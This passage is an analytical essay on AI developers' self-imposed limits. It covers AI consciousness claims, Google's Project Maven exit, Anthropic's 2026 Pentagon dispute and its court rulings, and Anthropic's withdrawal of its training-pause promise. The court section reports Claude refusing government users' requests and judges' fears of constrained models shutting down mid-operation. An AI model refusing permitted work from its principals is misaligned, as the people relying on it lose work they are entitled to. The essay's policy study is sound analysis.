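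Suleyman calls the arrival of seemingly conscious AI "inevitable", yet he also says that it will appear only if someone engineers it, and that anyone with a laptop could. One company's refusal can't prevent that, and he says he wants a norm against building it. He was trying to lead public opinion and may have been going against it. In a 2024 survey of 300 Americans by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, about two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of experience. Suleyman has some support within the industry. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, argues in an IBM article that being perceived as conscious would not help AI to make humanity wiser. Elgan (2026) notes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that OpenAI's version for teenagers is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, and objects that adults don't get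 the same protection.

Researchers on AI welfare, who study whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, think Suleyman is too confident in his position. He calls their work "both premature, and frankly dangerous". They reply that if a system did have experiences, training it to hide the signs of them would mislead everyone. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed in 2025 that an AI system should prompt emotional reactions that fit its moral status. By their standard, a system shouldn't make people grieve for it if it has no feelings, or look like a mere tool if it might have them.

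Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that a system has experiences. If its developer trained it to deny having them whether or not it does, the denial isn't evidence either way, and the researcher should still think 5% after hearing it. Someone who doesn't know about the training may be wrongly reassured by the denial. Suleyman could answer that the system's claims to have feelings were never good evidence either, because it learned to talk by imitating people who have them. That is a good reply about today's chatbots, but it only shows that nobody knows whether they have experiences, which is weaker than his conclusion that AIs "cannot be people – or moral beings".

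The welfare objection also doesn't apply to everything he would leave out. A developer that declines to give its system desires of its own conceals nothing. The objection does apply when a developer trains a finished system to deny having experiences, because the training changes only how the system describes itself. The developer could avoid much of this problem by having the product say that whether it has experiences is unsettled, and by letting outside researchers study a version without that training.

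## Military uses: Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

A developer that refuses military work turns down a customer with far more power over it than any chatbot user has. Google lost some business and took some criticism when it withdrew from a Pentagon project in 2018. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of its model, and the next day the president told every federal agency to stop using its products.

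### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, because its analysts didn't have time to watch it all. Google supplied AI tools and engineers under a contract it hadn't announced. When staff found out, several thousand signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review, but the protesters thought those images would help the military choose whom to kill.

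In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the Project Maven contract when it ran out the next year. Pichai then published a set of AI principles, which ruled out building weapons and any surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google would still work with the military on tasks such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

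After Google withdrew from Maven, Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work. By 2025, its main Maven contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion. Amazon and Microsoft said publicly that they would keep serving the military. The replaceability argument was therefore right about Maven, and Google's refusal never became a norm among its rivals.

In February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had stood for nearly seven years, and two of its leaders wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. OpenAI had already dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to the US military that November. By 2025 the leading American developers largely agreed on working for the military, but they had not settled which uses, if any, a supplier could rule out.

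### From a contract to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, partly through Palantir. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

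That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's new title for the secretary of defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

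On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national defence and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it.

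The Pentagon then made what it called its "best and final" offer, which Anthropic rejected (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). Anthropic published its explanation on 26 February, the same week that it dropped its promise to pause training. The explanation, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), gives different reasons for the two limits.

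Amodei objects to mass surveillance of Americans on principle. The government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into profiles of millions of people, and he thinks current law was not written to address this.

He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, because today's models are "simply not reliable enough". He accepts partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and thinks fully autonomous ones may one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but he says the Pentagon did not accept. Anthropic's limit on weapons is therefore conditional on reliability and much narrower than Google's in 2018, when Google refused to build weapons at all.

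### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, his statement could have cut Anthropic off from many of the largest companies in the United States, including some that supply its computing power.

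The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic's products from contracts involving national security systems. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter did not affect their other uses of Claude. He offered the military the models at nominal cost, with engineering support, until it had changed suppliers. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal memo in which he had accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about their new agreement.

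Negotiations had never fully stopped. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that justified calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

### What the rivals signed

xAI had also signed a contract for classified work by the time the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, after about two days of negotiation, and amended it on 2 March. Google and several other companies made agreements for classified work later that spring.

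OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, and a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), so outsiders can compare the wording with Anthropic's stated limits.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military uses, with two exceptions that apply even if the use is legal | "All lawful purposes" |
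| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" existing laws; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from brokers | Objects to using AI to combine it into profiles of people | The March amendment bars using it for deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, until the models are reliable and proper safeguards exist | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
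| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit | None that those same rules reserve for a human |
| Intelligence agencies | Supports lawful foreign intelligence work | Pentagon agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
| Enforcement | A promise in the contract | Cloud access only, OpenAI's own safeguards, cleared staff, and a right to terminate |

The weapons clauses differ most. OpenAI's clause forbids only what other rules, including the Pentagon's own policy, already forbid. The Pentagon directive it cites requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI relies instead on providing the model only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself. According to Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic thinks this makes no difference because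 the model would run in the cloud anyway. A distant computer could control a drone over a working data link, so OpenAI's safeguard is weaker than the company suggests.

On surveillance, the amended contract comes close to what Anthropic wanted. It covers purchased data, which current law leaves almost unregulated. Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the clause would be a real improvement if everyone applied it in good faith, but he also shows how a hostile government lawyer might evade it. US intelligence law defines "surveillance" roughly as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could say that searching a purchased database isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuing activity, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight might not count either.

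OpenAI claims that its contract has more safeguards than Anthropic's did. The court record partly supports this claim where enforcement is concerned. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change or switch off a model once the military had it. Mowshowitz, relying partly on private sources, describes much stronger monitoring by Anthropic, but the court's account is better evidence because the government did not dispute it. OpenAI runs its own safeguards and can update them, but its contract permits all lawful uses, and it is unclear whether OpenAI may block a request that the Pentagon considers lawful.

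OpenAI also said it had told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and had asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

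Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in their posts, and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. But the two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised the company and cleared it for secret work, and there was no record of officials calling it untrustworthy until the dispute became public. Lin also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and had misused the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". By then the government had conceded that Claude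 was technically no riskier than other AI models.

The judge blocked the designation under the older law, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.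 The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during an operation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. A difference in wording between the two laws helps explain how the courts could disagree. The law that Lin applied refers to an "adversary", but the 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, so the majority could find a risk without finding that Anthropic was hostile. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied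 on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

The courts also interpreted some of the same facts differently. Lin's order describes an incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, so the incident is weak evidence about the version built for national security. The majority's fear of a sudden shutdown also applies poorly to Anthropic, which had no access to the models the military was running. OpenAI, whose safeguards run live in the cloud, could interrupt an operation more easily.

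The majority's argument for deference is stronger. Judges are badly placed to decide how much unpredictability a military system can tolerate, and the Pentagon doesn't have to buy a product on terms it dislikes. But the Pentagon could have acted on that judgment by ending the contract.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but other agencies may use it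 and military contractors may deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

### Did the refusal cede ground?

Critics say that a company that refuses such work hands it to less careful companies and gives up any influence over it. Anthropic was in much the same position as Williams's George, who knew that a keener chemist would take the job if he turned it down. Hegseth had indicated that others could do the work when he mentioned his other vendors.

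The Pentagon got its general permission from OpenAI, which accepted "all lawful purposes" within a day of Anthropic's refusal. On autonomous weapons, the contract follows the Pentagon's own policy, which is close to what Anthropic had refused.

The Pentagon seems to have got less than it wanted on surveillance. According to Mowshowitz, its final talks with Anthropic broke down over analysing large amounts of public and commercial data about Americans. If his sources are right, on 2 March the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a restriction much like the one it had just refused Anthropic. OpenAI added that restriction after heavy public criticism of its first version of the contract, and the criticism was heavy largely because Anthropic had refused in public. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop OpenAI from making a deal, but it may have reduced the harm the deal would do. This is uncertain, since Mowshowitz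 sympathises with Anthropic, most of the contract is secret, and outsiders can't check how the military uses the models.

Changing suppliers also took time. In early March Claude was still the only large language model running on the Pentagon's classified networks, because xAI's and OpenAI's weren't ready. The military kept using it during the war with Iran, under a contract that still contained both limits.

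Anthropic probably gave up less influence than its critics suppose, because it couldn't see the military's requests or enforce its own terms. But it did lose the chance to influence the next set of rules from inside. The Pentagon told OpenAI that it planned a working group of leading AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, and a blacklisted company is badly placed to influence that group's decisions.

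The refusal also put far more revenue at risk than the $200 million contract. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions a year had replaced Claude with a competitor for its work with the US drug regulator. These figures come from a party to the lawsuit, and the injunction in March limited the damage. Even so, Anthropic said in April that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Most of that growth was unrelated to the Pentagon, so it shows that Anthropic could afford to refuse but isn't evidence that refusing was profitable.

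Anthropic's standing with the public and the industry seems to have improved. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Former military leaders, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians also filed briefs supporting the company. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in March over OpenAI's deal. Public sympathy from rivals' staff should help Anthropic recruit, though there are no good figures on how many people changed jobs because of the dispute.

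Parts of the government soon wanted to work with Anthropic again. After the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, its executives held talks with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. Lin took this as evidence that officials had never really feared sabotage. This renewed interest also suggests that Anthropic's position depended on having a model the government needed, and a weaker company might not have survived the same treatment.

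That is the main reason to doubt that others will follow. The norm cascade described by Finnemore and Sikkink depends on early adopters whom later ones want to imitate, and companies watching this dispute learned that refusing could bring a presidential ban and months in court. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Punishing one refusal makes the next company less willing to refuse, even if the courts eventually reverse the punishment.

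### Who decides what the military may do

The government's central argument is that if a supplier adds its own limits on military use, unelected people decide how the country fights. In a democracy, voters elect the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. The institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

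This is a serious argument, similar to the objection to developers setting norms for everyone. It is strongest where a supplier could interfere during an operation. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. No commander should have to call a software company during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei says it never wanted one. But even an offer to grant exceptions by phone sounds like a veto to the person who has to call. Fixed limits that both sides agree on in advance are much easier to defend.

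Anthropic replies that a supplier may decline to sell. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and can choose other contractors, and he repeatedly offered to help it change supplier. An article on Lawfare likewise notes that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". Anthropic wanted to sell with conditions, which restricts the buyer more than refusing to sell, but the Pentagon had accepted those conditions for two years and was free to stop. The democratic argument justifies ending the contract, but it gives no good reason to forbid an aircraft maker from using Claude in its accounts department.

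The argument also holds only if the law already contains the limits voters want. What counts as lawful depends partly on the Pentagon, which writes its own policy on autonomous weapons and can change it. For purchased data, it depends on privacy laws written before AI was used on such data. An "any lawful use" clause therefore protects people least where the law is most outdated, and that is where a developer's own limits matter most.

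A supplier's limits are a poor substitute for legislation, since they bind only one company and no longer apply when the customer changes supplier. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying Americans' data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. If it had become law, much of what Anthropic refused to do would have been illegal for the Pentagon's other suppliers too.

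## Anthropic's promise to pause training, and its withdrawal

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic withdrew a promise that had restrained the company itself rather than its customers. Since September 2023, it had said it would stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't make them safe enough. A pause depended on danger signs in Anthropic's own models, regardless of what rivals did.

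### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, the US government's graded rules for handling dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level paired a capability threshold (a dangerous skill the company would test for) with the safeguards that a model with that skill required. The policy covered only catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by a model.

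| Level | What the model can do | Needed to train and store it | Needed before anyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 (Claude 2, in 2023) | Shows early signs of dangerous skills, but too unreliably to help anyone | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for level 3 | A usage policy, and training to refuse harmful requests |
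| 3 | Makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Security that criminals would probably fail to beat and that states could beat only at great expense | Automatic detection of misuse, and expert testing that finds no risk of catastrophe |
| 4 and above | Anthropic would define these before training level 3 models | | |

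Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company told the British government that this was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. This was a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma because Anthropic didn't have to know when a danger would arrive. It only had to know what it would do when its tests found one, and it would be testing while it could still easily stop.

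In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the second version widened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections.

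The promise never led Anthropic to announce a pause, but it did push the company to develop classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched these on in May 2025 to meet level 3. It also loosened some of its rules. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. In May, the month it activated level 3, it decided that the security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were more likely to lead to misuse. That may be right, but a promise only loosely binds a company that can change the standard just before it has to meet it.

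### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of version 3.0 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind. By March 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. By then legislators had begun to require them.

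| Rule | What developers must do | Must they ever stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | In the extreme, yes, but each company sets its own thresholds and nobody enforces them |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office | Signatories agree to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, by criteria they choose |
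| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | No, and a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents | No. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not |

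Of the cases so far, this one is the best evidence that a voluntary practice can come before law and shape it. California enacted SB 53 two years after Anthropic published its policy, and the law requires a document much like the one Anthropic had invented for itself. Laws on face recognition took far longer to arrive and owed little to Google's refusal.

Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, though. In the first version of its policy, it thanks the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) for developing the general idea, and cites proposals that the British, European and American governments were already working on. Several companies wrote their frameworks only after governments asked them to at the Seoul summit.

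Writing down how a company assesses its risks was the least demanding part of the policy, and it spread most easily. The Seoul commitments and the EU code also adopted a version of the pause on paper, but under each of these rules the developer chooses the threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but that power covers models on the market and doesn't set a point at which training must pause.

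The laws may even discourage firm promises. In California, a developer that ignores its published framework can be fined up to $1 million, so it has a reason to promise less. This doesn't necessarily explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, since the company keeps a separate document for its legal duties. But the incentive means that a legislature that wants companies to be ready to pause will have to write the pause into the law.

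### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits that sentence. It lists what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do. The company says of the latter recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

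The two lists differ most for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model be able to argue strongly that even thieves backed by the most capable states couldn't steal and misuse it, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep complete records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. It lowered none of the safeguards already in place, including those against chemical and biological weapons.

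Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of disclosure. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the policy says are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, a Risk Report explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. The policy requires outside review of the report only if it covers a model that has passed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

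The policy also requires Anthropic to take three steps if the industry's overall risk is high and its reason for continuing is partly that other developers' models are dangerous too. It must compare itself with those developers, describe its efforts to get governments to act, and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. In 2023 the policy did not allow Anthropic to use rivals' models as an excuse, but by 2026 it did, provided the company followed this procedure.

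Some promises to delay survive in Appendix A, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
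- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of the appendix's promises covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are closely matched and some are careless.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The announcement adds that the thresholds had proved blurry. Claude could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and stronger models were available by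 the time it ended. The federal government had shown little interest in safety. Some safeguards that higher levels would probably need were beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

The last of these reasons is the best, because if the promised measures were impossible, keeping the promise would have meant pausing training. The timing suggests that a pause was no longer a distant prospect. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the policy's next threshold for AI research, but said that such judgments were becoming harder to make with confidence.

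The argument about careless rivals is a form of the replaceability argument. As the earlier calculation showed, it works only if Anthropic, by going ahead, makes those rivals much less likely to do harm. Anthropic asserts this in the policy without trying to estimate it, and concedes that the situation the policy describes "has not yet arisen".

### The version now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and keeps the structure of version 3.0. Anthropic's website still listed it as the current policy on 2 December 2026. Since April, Anthropic has also stated in the appendix that it remains free to hold back in other circumstances, and that even then it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This describes the company's attitude but doesn't specify what evidence would lead to a pause.

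The later versions also redefined the threshold for AI research. A developer crosses it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. A developer also crosses it if AI capabilities are improving at double the normal rate, or it expects them to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold improvement in a normal year, a year at double the rate brings 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Since July, the threshold doesn't count as crossed if AI tools are only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

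In November 2026 Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's stock market filing of 10 November, which bases this judgment "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The announcement may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already passed the threshold by then.

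Under the old policy, dramatic acceleration of this kind required security against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it lacked that security. Under the new one, crossing the threshold requires more research, more disclosure and sometimes an outside review. The delays in the appendix probably don't apply, because Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence of a long lead when OpenAI had released a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within about three months. Anthropic did delay a training run late in 2026, but by then it was no longer publicly committed to doing so.

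The nonbinding goals have had some effect. Anthropic had aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It reported reaching that goal in October 2026, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The same month it set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But Anthropic chooses these goals and grades itself on them, and missing one doesn't halt any of its work.

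### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it makes it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic or for the labs to coordinate. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told him that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once rebuked a critic for doubting it, saying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and pointing to the bold type on the second page. Habryka thinks this impression helped Anthropic a lot because it made working there more respectable among people worried about AI.

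Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. He grants that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He also thinks hard commitments are a poor tool when nobody knows enough to choose them well. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how willing governments and competitors would be to coordinate by 2026. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

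The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should never have published it and should now answer for doing so. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change openly, which he prefers to a quiet breach later.

The critics have the better case on the narrower question of whether there was a promise. The second version of the policy made an exception if a rival had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and the exception came with a duty to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic didn't invoke that exception but removed the promise before the situation arose. It had advertised the promise to a government as the policy's most notable feature. A company that reserves the right to revise a commitment can't fairly be accused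 of lying when it does so, but people who planned around the commitment have still lost something.

Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively, then came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

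They have a point about honesty, but the third option doesn't remove the temptation in the second. A company that is allowed to go ahead if its rivals are equally dangerous still has an incentive to conclude that they are. Version 3.0 does at least require the company to state the total risk, not only its own share.

Williams and Freund also worry that the many companies that copied Anthropic's framework may now copy the retreat without adding the new disclosures. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the danger unacceptable but justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. And if the real obstacle is that no company can act alone, they say, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei partly answered that last criticism in his June essay, which called for a government power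 to block dangerous models.

Mowshowitz has said he will publicly acknowledge that he was wrong if Anthropic makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

### The race to the precipice

Anthropic's fear that the least careful developers would set the pace has a mathematical counterpart, published ten years before the first version of its policy. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four quantities:

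- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the teams' hostility, which the paper calls enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

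Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and each knows both numbers. If both were completely safe, the stronger team would win with a score of −0.2 against −0.5, with no risk of disaster. But the weaker team could cut its safety to 0.6, score −0.1 and win, with a 40% chance of disaster. To prevent this, the stronger team has to cut its own safety until the weaker team no longer gains by trying to overtake it.

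If the teams are fully hostile, that point comes when the stronger team's safety has fallen to 0.3. Its score is then 0.5, which the weaker team can't beat even by taking no precautions. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

If hostility is only 0.5, the stronger team can stay at a safety level of 0.6. The weaker team could still win by dropping its safety to just under 0.3, but that would give it only about a 30% chance of a success worth 1. It does just as well by letting its rival win, which gives it a 60% chance of a success worth 0.5. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

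The calculation changes when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the hostility between teams. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by d. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half.

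Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might give the teams, with µ at 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
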